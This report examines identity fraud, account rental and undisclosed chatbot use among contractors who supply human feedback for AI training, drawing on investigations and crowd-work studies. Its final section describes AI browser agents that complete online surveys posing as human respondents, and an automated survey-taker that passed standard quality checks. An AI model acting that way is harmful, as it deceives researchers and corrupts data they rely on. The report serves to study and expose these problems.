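# Identity fraud, outsourcing and undisclosed AI use among the workers who supply human feedback to AI

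## What is human feedback, and who supplies it?

Human feedback is the judgements, example answers, grading criteria and attack attempts that people produce to train or test an AI model. The companies that train models (labs, for short) buy it from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage the contractors who produce it. The contractors work by the task or by the hour and usually aren't anyone's employees. Some pose as other people, working on accounts they have bought, rented or borrowed. Others use their own names but hand the work to a chatbot, which the vendors forbid. In both cases, the lab may not notice that it is training its model on something other than what it paid for.

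The simplest form of human feedback is the demonstration. A contractor reads a prompt and writes the answer a good assistant would give, and the model learns to imitate it. For a preference label, the contractor instead reads two or more answers from a model and records which is best. The intuition behind preference labels, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

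A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. One of Lambert's examples has ten criteria for grading answers to a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts. Some are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and the rest are softer principles, such as leaving out irrelevant detail. A language model can apply the list to any number of answers, so a contractor's criteria can still be used for grading long after the contractor has moved to another job.

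Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Vendors also sell a milder form of this work. Dzieza (2026) describes contractors writing "stumpers", which are requests that a model cannot yet handle, along with rubrics and ideal answers for them. The article, *You Could Be Next*, is a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers.

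### From one comparison to a trained model

A contractor might see a user's question about a tax form and two possible answers. Answer A reads smoothly but gets the deadline wrong, while Answer B is clumsy but correct. She marks B as better, perhaps on a five-point scale, although in published work researchers usually reduce such ratings to a win or loss before training. Her choice becomes a record of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

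Thousands of these records train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single numerical score. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones, and the gap between two scores represents the odds that a person would choose one answer over the other. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the lab gives the chatbot new prompts and the reward model scores its replies. Training shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it began. No person needs to read the replies at this stage. If other contractors also preferred correct deadlines to smooth prose, the chatbot learns that preference and applies it to questions none of them saw. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference labels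 (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*), but they depend on the labels just as much.

A small number of people can change a model a great deal this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which about 40 contractors were hired through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI. The demonstrations covered some 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so a single ranking, whether honest or false, yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. After the training, contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

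AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once did. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Models have largely replaced people for demonstrations but only partly for preference labels, and labs still treat human data as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but carry biases that show up systematically in the trained model. A lab can use either kind, or a blend, if it knows which it has. When a contractor secretly uses a chatbot, the lab pays the human rate for AI labels and will mistake their systematic bias for ordinary human noise.

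### The chain from lab to contractor

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) places data providers such as Scale AI and Mercor upstream of the labs, along with chipmakers and cloud companies. Lambert describes a smaller purchase, in which a lab pays about $500,000 for preference labels delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. The lab and vendor agree on detailed instructions beforehand, and the lab expects to discard more of the early batches than the late ones. Lambert adds that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action, so quality was already a concern before anyone asked who was doing the work.

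Vendors often reach contractors through a platform with a different name. Outlier, for instance, belongs to Scale AI, whose customers included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft when Nieman Lab published *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025). A recruiter may also be involved. A former freelance journalist in Dzieza's feature clicked on a LinkedIn post from a firm called Crossing Hurdles and landed on Mercor's site, where an AI named Melvin interviewed her on camera. The job offer came with a background check and monitoring software for her computer. Her managers referred to the lab, which buys from Mercor rather than from her, only as "the client".

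Contractors also check other contractors. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents on OpenAI projects. According to one document, more than 10,000 contractors work on some projects. Another contains instructions for contractors who review their colleagues' work and catch AI use in it. These reviewers come from the same labour pool as the people they check, so the same doubts apply to them.

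The vendors' own figures are a poor guide to how many people do this work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote of more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". The post, from November 2026, also announced $750 million of new investment at a $20 billion valuation. Dzieza had earlier reported the company's figure for people working in a given week as about 30,000. Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which cites Bloomberg. That would be 80 cents each for five million people, or about $130 each for 30,000, which looks like a day's part-time work. Most of the five million must therefore be earning little or nothing. Scale AI's claim to more than 700,000 graduates probably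 calls for similar caution.

Weinberg and Hornstein's article in The Information, *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, cites financial documents that put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills. The company has around 400 full-time staff, or about one for every 75 contractors if 30,000 still work for it each week. Online Journalism Awards' *the invisible labor of ai* includes an estimate of $10 billion a year for the wider industry. The wording could refer to Mercor alone, but Mercor's revenue is far too low for that.

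Dzieza counts only about half a dozen AI companies that buy this data in bulk, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been Mercor clients. A false account at one large vendor could therefore supply data to more than one lab.

### From general labelling to specialist work

Much of the data work behind AI is still cheap and unspecialized. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes people who do microtasks in homes, informal premises and company offices, most of them through global platforms such as Microworkers, Appen and Clickworker. Their work is low-paid and precarious, and the customers are typically technology companies in richer countries.

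By Dzieza's account, general grading had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful, so labs began to want a different kind of feedback. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs, and a model can learn from the result by trial and error. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so labs began paying professionals to write rubrics that serve as one. Vendors now advertise for chefs, police sergeants, archivists and wildlife scientists. The copywriting job that attracted the former journalist promised $45 an hour or more, while the journalists Nieman Lab interviewed at Outlier earned $17 to $35.

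The shift to higher-paid work is uneven, though. On one project, Mercor paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos for Meta. It then ended the project and invited them back to do the same job for $16 an hour.

A worker's identity matters more when the work is specialist. A lab that buys a lawyer's opinion of a contract is paying for legal expertise, so it needs to know that the contractor is a lawyer. It hardly needs to know who labeled a photograph as containing a cat, because it can check the label by looking at the photograph.

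### What a lab takes for granted

A lab that trains on a submission assumes that a real person made it, that this person has the identity, location and skills listed on the account, that the judgement is the person's own, and that different accounts belong to different people.

How much each one matters depends on what the lab wants the judgement for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for contractors. First, they may extend the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time for. An impostor who applies those standards well does little damage. Second, they may supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, its value depends on the contractor's expertise, and a fake pharmacist's opinion is worth very little. If it concerns what a community thinks or how it speaks, contractors need to belong to that community or know it well, which is presumably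 why vendors advertise for speakers of "Spanish (Mexico)" or "French (Canada)". Third, contractors may have a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public whose choices count because of who they are. In that role, a false location or a second account corrupts the result even if every answer is sensible.

Labs often give the same task to several contractors and take the majority view, which relies on the assumption that the contractors are separate people. Suppose three contractors each pick the better answer 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If one person runs all three accounts and gives the same answer on each, the majority is right only 70% of the time, but the accounts agree perfectly, which looks to the lab like high quality. Three separate people who all consult the same chatbot produce much the same effect.

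Each of the practices in the table breaks at least one of these assumptions.

| Practice | What happens | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Someone passes an identity or skill check as another person, or lets another person pass it for them | The contractor has the claimed identity, location and skills |
| Account resale | The holder of a verified account sells it, and the buyer works under the seller's name | The contractor has the claimed identity, location and skills |
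| Account rental | The holder lets another person work on the account for a share of the pay | The contractor has the claimed identity, location and skills |
| Subcontracting | The holder keeps control of the account but passes tasks to other people | The judgement is the account holder's own |
| Duplicate accounts | One person works on several accounts | Different accounts belong to different people |
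| Undisclosed AI use | The contractor submits an AI model's output or judgement as their own | The judgement is the contractor's own; if the process is fully automated, also that a real person made the submission |

One submission can involve identity fraud, outsourcing and undisclosed AI use at once. For example, a nurse in Ohio might pass a vendor's checks and then rent out the account. The renter, who lives abroad and has no medical training, rents four more accounts and uses a chatbot to answer on all five. A vendor that spots the chatbot on one account will log a case of AI use and close that account, but may never learn about the rental or the other four accounts.

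What counts as AI use also depends on the rules of the task. Contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs over AI use, and the instructions that Cox obtained forbid reviewers to use even Grammarly or AI translation. Under those rules, a reviewer who corrects her grammar with software is committing an offence, even though she still makes her own judgement, unlike a reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's verdict. A count of AI use that includes both is a poor measure of how much of the feedback is false.

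Honest error and honest disagreement are a different matter, and both are common. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed at about the same rate. A separate group of contractors who had taken no screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77%. It is therefore normal for a contractor to disagree with a colleague on a quarter of comparisons, at least on open-ended writing tasks like these, and a high rate of agreement does not prove that anyone vetted the contractors well. Coyne would add that some disagreement is informative, since a split vote may be the correct answer if the lab wants to know what the public finds offensive.

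Workers can also act in bad faith without using a false name or a chatbot. One contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they paid no attention and chose at random, or picked the worst answer on purpose. This person would pass an identity check, and an AI detector would have nothing to examine. When the whole submission is a click on a fixed option, any one of those choices looks exactly like an honest difference of opinion.

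## How do people come to work under someone else's account?

The country on a contractor's account determines which tasks the vendor offers and how much they pay. People in countries where the vendor offers low rates or no work can therefore gain a lot by working on an account that belongs to someone in a richer country. Some account holders are willing to sell or share their accounts.

### What a foreign account is worth

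Outlier hires around the world and pays the customary rate in each country, according to *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems. The company's adverts support this. It offers Telugu speakers in India up to $7.50 an hour in *Fluent in Telugu?*, Malay speakers in Malaysia up to $11 in *Fluent in Malay?*, and Mandarin speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain up to $20 in *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?*. All three jobs require workers to read, write and evaluate text fluently. Location probably explains much of the gap in pay, though demand for the languages may also differ.

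Two Scale AI job posts list location among the factors that set pay. One has a top rate of $17 an hour (₹1,426) for maths experts, and the other gives an average of $20.50 to $32.50 an hour for coders in the United States, although coding and maths are different jobs. But Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* has a single ceiling of $15 an hour for English speakers anywhere in the world.

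Location can determine who may apply for the best-paid work. Outlier has advertised up to $150 an hour for machine learning expertise, but only to people in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, Puerto Rico, Britain and the United States, so an equally qualified engineer in Nairobi can't apply under her own name.

Okeke (2026) reports in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that Outlier's app rejects Nigerian phone numbers at sign-up, although the platform has some work for speakers of Yoruba and Hausa. DataAnnotation, a rival that advertises general work from $20 an hour, recruits mainly in the United States. The work still open to Nigerians is low-paid, such as basic tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk for $2 to $5 an hour.

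Kenyans lost access to this kind of work in March 2024, when Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, told its Kenyan workers by email that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location", according to Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*. Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, writes that Scale AI also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month.

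For some Kenyans the trouble had begun months earlier. After losing the same job, Okinyi (2024) collected other workers' testimony in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*. In December 2023 the payment service AirTM announced that it was investigating money earned through Remotasks. It later froze workers' accounts, saying they had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. One interviewee could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Another had been saving for her newborn baby.

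Remotasks' parent company gave the news agency AFP a different explanation. It acknowledged that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Each version could be true for some workers. Either way, many Kenyans now knew how to do the work but had no account to do it on.

Even contractors in rich countries earn less than the adverts suggest. Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, the reporters who investigated the account market, also interviewed more than 50 contractors for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One of them, John, worked for Outlier from Brighton at $15 an hour. He spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training, so he actually earned $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier contractors estimated that, counting all their unpaid time, they earned $7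 an hour in Germany, less than $5 in the United States and around $4 in Portugal. These are individual estimates, and others may earn more.

The workers with the most to gain from renting are probably those who would otherwise earn the least. If an American account pays $20 an hour and the worker keeps 40%, a share the reporters offered in one of their tests, he earns $8 an hour, or $6 if a quarter of his time is unpaid, as it was for John. The Telugu speaker in India, with the same unpaid quarter, would earn about $5.60 on his own account, so renting would gain him almost nothing. A Nigerian who would otherwise earn $2 to $5 an hour would gain more, as would a Kenyan whose platform has closed.

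### How accounts change hands

Someone who buys an account outright pays once and keeps all the earnings, but loses the purchase price if the vendor closes the account the next day. Renting spreads this risk, since the owner takes a share only if the account earns money. Owners don't have to look for renters, because contractors in Europe and North America receive emails from strangers in poorer countries who offer to work on their accounts for a cut of the pay.

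Some people run the business at a larger scale, collecting accounts from several countries and finding workers for them. These managers may never do a task themselves. Others open new accounts to order. They look for a resident of a country where workers are paid well who will lend a name, a phone number and an identity document, and then use the account or sell it.

People also share accounts informally, often with someone they know. Members of a family may take turns on a single account whenever one of them has time. A specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that delivery riders share accounts too, especially with undocumented migrants who can't get one legally, and that some do it for friends without charging. According to another expert, accounts in South America can serve as currency, and a platform worker may sell a valuable one to pay off a debt. Each account carries one name, so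 a couple taking turns looks the same to a lab as a manager with a hired team.

None of these arrangements requires a forged passport. Sign-up is largely automated. The applicant supplies a name, an address, a phone number, identity and tax details, and a way to receive payment. In a rental, all of these can be genuine, because the owner does live in Spain or Canada and did apply. The worker then only has to make their internet connection appear to come from the owner's country, which commercial services can do. A check at sign-up can confirm that the owner exists, but not who later does the work.

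### AlgorithmWatch's undercover tests

Bird and Schepers tested the market twice, posing first as a man who had money to spend and was willing to lend his identity, and then as an account owner looking for workers.

The first test started from a Facebook post that promised more than $1,000 a week and showed a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. Different profiles had posted the same WhatsApp link in several Facebook groups. The link led to a chat of about 1,000 members called "Remotask Accounts", which had no apparent official connection to Remotasks. The organiser, who had a Kenyan phone number, claimed to possess verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. The reporters joined as "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number.

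Felix, who also had a Kenyan number, contacted Bartolome directly. He wanted to open an Outlier account in the name of someone in Spain, to use himself or possibly to sell. He asked for Bartolome's personal details and began the application through a connection that appeared to be Spanish. Outlier sent a confirmation message to Bartolome's phone and then asked for a photo of his identity document. The reporters broke off contact at that point, so they never learned whether Outlier would have approved the account. Felix said he prepared ten false accounts a day, though he had reason to exaggerate to a potential partner.

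Bartolome also tried to buy an account. Rehan, another man with a Kenyan number, offered him one for $70 that supposedly paid $35 an hour. Bartolome sent the money through the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Rehan then said the account needed a "fraud extension" for another $30. Bartolome paid that too, but gave up when Rehan asked for $50 more. He had spent $100 and received nothing. A more experienced buyer might have been suspicious of the price, since an account that really paid $35 an hour would earn back its $70 in two hours.

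Another member of the chat then invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud against a Spanish hypermarket chain. AlgorithmWatch presents the trade as the work of criminal networks, and this invitation is its most direct evidence for this. Later in the article, the reporters say more cautiously that account managers and workers may belong to such networks.

For the second test, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who needed people to work on Outlier accounts. Their advert in a Facebook group offered 40% of the earnings. Sanjib, from India, didn't want the job but offered to sell access to an Indian account for $25. He was finding few buyers because Indian accounts pay so little. The other six people who spoke to Tudor were from Kenya, and all said they could get past the platform's location checks.

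Victor claimed experience in maths, chemistry and biology. He showed Tudor a Canadian account he said he had worked on the week before, though it had no tasks that week. He called Tudor's 40% "not bad" but said the Canadian owner gave him 50%. Jonathan, a mathematical problem-solver from Nairobi, said he had worked on an Italian account until the project ended. He sent images showing dates, project names and the Italian internet address he used.

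Mugo said he managed a capable team in Kenya but had no accounts for it, because Outlier had blocked all 40 of his for fraud. He didn't know how Outlier had detected them, though he was sure it wasn't through the disguised connections. His figure of 40 may be unreliable, because he also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, which the reporters thought unlikely since the company had already left Kenya.

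The reporters took the second test no further than these conversations. Jonathan's images are the closest thing in either test to proof that someone completed work on another person's account, but he supplied them himself while looking for a job. The reporters could not determine how good his work was or whether a lab had used it. Outlier told them that every contributor must pass identity verification, but a rented account meets that condition if its owner once passed.

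### How large is the market?

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 "groups and pieces of content" after Business Insider raised the matter. That total could include single posts, so Meta may have closed far fewer than 40 groups. Sellers also advertise on WhatsApp and Telegram. Internal documents show that Scale AI has been dealing with fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

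Business Insider likens the trade to account sharing in food delivery and ride-hailing, where the numbers are better known. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 80 Facebook groups in which people traded driver accounts for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. Fortune (2025) reported that the groups had as many as 800,000 users and that one post offered an Uber Eats account for rent for as little as $65. The number of groups is similar, but the AI market may not be as big, because group sizes can vary widely and many members may only be looking. Delivery fraud is also easier to notice, because a customer can compare the driver at the door with the photo in the app, while a lab never sees the person who wrote a rubric.

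An advert for an account is weak evidence that anyone has worked under it. Rehan's account may never have existed, and the same is presumably true of many other advertised accounts. One seller can post in a dozen groups, as the repeated WhatsApp link suggests, which makes the market look bigger than it is. But a brother who lends his account to his sister doesn't advertise, and neither does a renter who has found a reliable owner. The trade could therefore be smaller or larger than the adverts suggest.

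No one has published a rate for account resale or rental. A useful rate would also have to specify whether it measures the share of accounts or the share of work, because the two can differ widely. Most Outlier contributors work 5 to 10 hours a week, according to the company's adverts, and some work up to 40. If 2% of accounts were rented out and the renters worked 40 hours a week while everyone else worked 8, the rented accounts would supply about 9% of the hours. These figures are invented, but people who pay for access to an account have good reason to use it as much as they can.

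The largest claim about false locations comes from an opinion piece, *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*. Ukoh (2026) writes that Nigerians worked quietly on Outlier for months, until TikTok creators posted guides to evading its location checks along with screenshots of their earnings. According to Ukoh, thousands of new accounts followed, and Outlier responded by demanding government identification and suspending thousands of people. The story is plausible, but Ukoh names no company source or suspended worker. Okeke also describes a black market in foreign accounts, but probably drew on AlgorithmWatch's reporting, since both list the same three platforms and the same three countries of origin.

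### The people shut out

Many of the people on borrowed accounts may be good at the job. Victor told Tudor that the quality of the work mattered, and that other people had their accounts suspended for poor work. He was promoting himself, but the reasoning is sound. If vendors remove careless workers fastest, those who last on a false account will tend to be competent, and the cases vendors know about will make the group look worse than it is.

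Even a competent worker on a false account could mislead the lab when a task depends on nationality. A mathematician in Nairobi may not know what sounds natural to an Italian, for example, though their proofs are just as correct on an Italian account. Much of the work closed to Kenyans and Nigerians, including the machine learning job at $150 an hour, doesn't obviously depend on nationality.

Okeke argues that Nigeria has the skilled English speakers this work needs, but that the platforms' policies keep them out. On this view, the black market is a sign of how many people want the work. Vendors can reply that a person who lies about where they live may lie about other things, and that a lab is entitled to know who trains its model. Both points are fair, but the policy also makes it harder to tell honest people from dishonest ones. If a vendor bars a country, people who live there can work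 for it only under false pretences. When the vendor finds their accounts, it counts them as fraud from that country, which seems to justify the ban.

Account buyers and sellers are exposed too, since both risk scams and leaks of their private information, according to Business Insider. The vendor pays whoever set up the account, so a renter depends on the owner to pass on the agreed share and can hardly complain to the vendor if the owner doesn't. Someone who lends an identity to a stranger like Felix has little control over what else he does with it.

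Contractors can also lose their pay without being shown any proof of fraud. One in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had compared AI answers for Outlier for about five hours a day over three days and earned $20 to $30. The contractor said Outlier then suspended the account for a breach of policy, gave no proper explanation and paid nothing. Outlier may have had grounds that the contractor left out or didn't know about, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the suspension was correct.

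### Fake applicants for IT jobs

In a more notorious form of identity fraud in remote hiring, North Koreans have for several years posed as applicants from other countries to get remote IT work. Their earnings go towards North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Gerut (2026) reports in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* that thousands have worked undetected at large American companies, often with the help of accomplices in the United States. In April 2026 a court sentenced a New Jersey man to nine years in prison for leading a ring that had placed workers in more than 100 companies.

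The North Korean schemes resemble account rental in that a worker abroad takes a job that the employer believes has gone to a local resident. The convictions and hiring figures in Gerut's article concern IT jobs, so they don't show whether North Korean workers have also sold human feedback. AlgorithmWatch doesn't link any of the people it met to North Korea, but it wasn't investigating state-run schemes, so its findings can't rule them out.

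Endorsed, a start-up that sells software for screening job candidates, estimates that the share of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States with patterns linked to North Korean schemes rose from 11% in the third quarter of 2024 to 44% a year later, and then to 47% in the most recent quarter. The company benefits when employers worry about impostors. Software flagged these applications as medium or high risk, but nobody has confirmed that North Koreans sent them all. The patterns include common features such as a Texas address or a past job at Amazon, and Endorsed's chief executive, David Head, says that such traits alone, even several together, should never make an applicant suspicious. The figure also doesn't show how many of the applicants were hired. One operator can send hundreds of applications and get no job, so even a correct count of false applications would greatly overstate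 the share of false employees.

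## How often do online workers use AI on tasks meant for people?

Undisclosed AI use is easier to measure than account rental, because a researcher can hire online workers, set them a task and record how they do it. Most researchers who have tried this used either Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace for small tasks, or Prolific, which recruits people for surveys and experiments.

Neither site is a vendor like Scale AI or Mercor, but the work can look similar. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026), 321 people on Prolific earned $10 an hour to read Reddit posts and choose from a short list how distressed each author seemed. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of those 100, 58 had asked workers to evaluate AI models' output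 and 38 had gathered data to train machine learning models.

Forty-four of the 100 researchers had also noticed answers that they thought an AI had written. This counts researchers, so one who found a single such answer among thousands counts the same as one who found hundreds. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had themselves used AI to fill in parts of this survey, which had no instruction against it.

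### An early estimate from Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early and much-cited estimate. Around 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, they paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. The instructions didn't mention AI, so using it broke no rule. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries they generated with ChatGPT.

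The classifier gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being AI-written. 21 summaries (46%) scored above 50%, and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. The published range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs, and the statistical uncertainty is wider. With so few summaries, from only 44 workers, the two confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, since workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything and the classifier classified all five as human-written.

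The researchers chose this task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, which makes it a poor guide to tasks in general. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, moved the task to Prolific the next month and again estimated that about a third of answers were AI-written. Zulkey (2024) reported for Stanford's business school that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. These figures agree partly by coincidence, because the summarising experiments estimated the share of AI-written answers to one tedious task, while the survey counted people who said they had ever used AI to answer questions.

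### One survey on two platforms

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a more typical task, a survey about drones and privacy. They ran it in July and August 2025 with 250 people in the United States, all with approval rates above 98% for their earlier work. It had multiple-choice and open questions, took about five minutes and paid $1.25, or $15 an hour. They counted someone as an AI user if a chatbot had helped to write at least one open answer, even if it only tidied the grammar, because they couldn't distinguish that from more extensive help.

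To find these people, the researchers recorded typing, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and also pasted in text from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once for every open question, and anyone who admitted to using AI when asked at the end. They could not confirm that any particular person had used a chatbot.

| Platform | Version of the survey | People | Suspected AI users |
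|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes, with copy and paste disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

On the basic survey, Xu and Malkin flagged 41 of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk and 4 of 50 on Prolific, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But the 49 Mechanical Turk participants may not have been separate people. About 41% of them, and none of those on Prolific, came from closely related internet addresses, which could mean that one person or team was running several accounts.

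The differences within Prolific are much less certain. The 8% rate rests on four people and is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. When an opening page asked participants to agree to finish the survey without AI, the number flagged fell from four to none, which could easily be chance. Only one person was flagged in the ten-minute version, so it reveals little about the effect of doubling the survey's length. All 150 people on Prolific said they had not used AI, including the five whom Xu and Malkin suspected. On the basic Mechanical Turk survey, 39% said they had used it.

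Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk appeared to cut AI use from 83.7% to 27.5%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the usual method of flagging people depended on pasting, so Xu and Malkin had to judge each response individually. The data also got worse. About 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies. Another 14% left no keystroke record, probably because they had switched off the survey's tracking code.

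Only 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had understood the survey, compared with 91% of the others. Every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly, so they suspect that these people used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. If the job had been preference labelling, which is done by clicking, the lab would have received only careless answers.

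A larger sample gave a similar rate for Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) analysed the keystrokes of 928 people in three studies between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to discourage this. Some may have got the text from another person rather than a chatbot. The 9% were also more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant, so some may have been disguising where they were, as people who rent foreign accounts do.

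### Matching ChatGPT histories to Prolific records

All of these estimates infer AI use from the traces it leaves or from what people admit. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined workers' chats directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They recontacted Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an unrelated study, and asked them to upload their Prolific records too. The 408 people with usable records had made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

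The researchers looked for messages sent to ChatGPT between the start and finish of each submission, and found some in 12,564 cases. An AI model then read those exchanges and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied at least part of what the study required. Polishing an answer the worker had already written didn't count. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the cases by hand and agreed with the model on 88.

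This procedure found AI assistance in 7,100 submissions, or 1%. Yet 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once.

Both figures can be right because these workers had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who asked ChatGPT for help once in three years is included in the 68% but barely affects the 1%. The 68% is surprisingly low. If every submission had the same 1% chance of involving ChatGPT, a worker would have a 68% chance of having used it after only 115 submissions, and nearly everyone with an average number of submissions would have used it.

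ChatGPT use was very uneven. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, made 64% of the assisted submissions, or more than 200 each. Without them, the overall rate would fall to 0.4%. The published totals imply that even these 21 people, as a group, used ChatGPT on only 5 or 6% of their submissions. In 40% of assisted submissions, the worker had a single exchange with ChatGPT, which suggests that people turned to it for a particular question and answered the others themselves.

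About half of the assisted submissions (53%) involved what Sehgal and colleagues call bounded responses, whose possible answers are set in advance. These include fixed-choice responses such as ratings, but also numbers, names and the results of calculations, so the share that consisted only of clicks is probably lower. Prolific's own detector of AI assistance examines only open-ended answers, so it would miss all of these. In 55% of assisted submissions, people used ChatGPT for help with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, which is the kind of answer that preference labeling collects.

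Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment and 99.7% of the others. In 61 cases, the chat contained study instructions that prohibited AI. Sixty of these had reached a payment decision, and the researchers paid for all 60. In most other cases the study's rules were unknown, so it is unclear what share of the 7,100 broke a rule. Some studies may have allowed or even invited AI use.

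The true rate for Prolific could be higher or lower than 1%. Weekly ChatGPT users presumably get more help from it than other workers do, which pushes the estimate up. But 76% of them also used other chatbots, such as Gemini or Claude, whose chats the researchers didn't see. People who cheat a lot may also be reluctant to hand over the evidence. Those who declined to upload their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is some reassurance, but only 767 of the 2,884 people eligible for the earlier study had donated their chats.

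Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11% said they had used AI on a study. Others saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true, which concealed their individual answers, and this method gave 14%. Both results look low compared with the chat histories. About 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it on a study, the total would be at least 43%. Either the donors are unusual or most workers who have used AI on a study forget or deny it, even when their answer is anonymous.

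### Fully automated participants

An AI agent that operates a web browser can complete a survey with no person answering any of it. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for such agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their check flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged responses were probably from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were poor, while real AI agents that the researchers ran through the survey did better than the human participants on nearly every measure.

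Prolific paid for this study. Two of its authors work there and a third used to advise the company, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The findings suit Prolific, and its chief executive cited them in an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), which also offered customers double their money back for any response by an AI agent. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an automated survey-taker that passed standard quality checks, declined to join the project. He told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the findings while Prolific keeps its detection tool from outside researchers.

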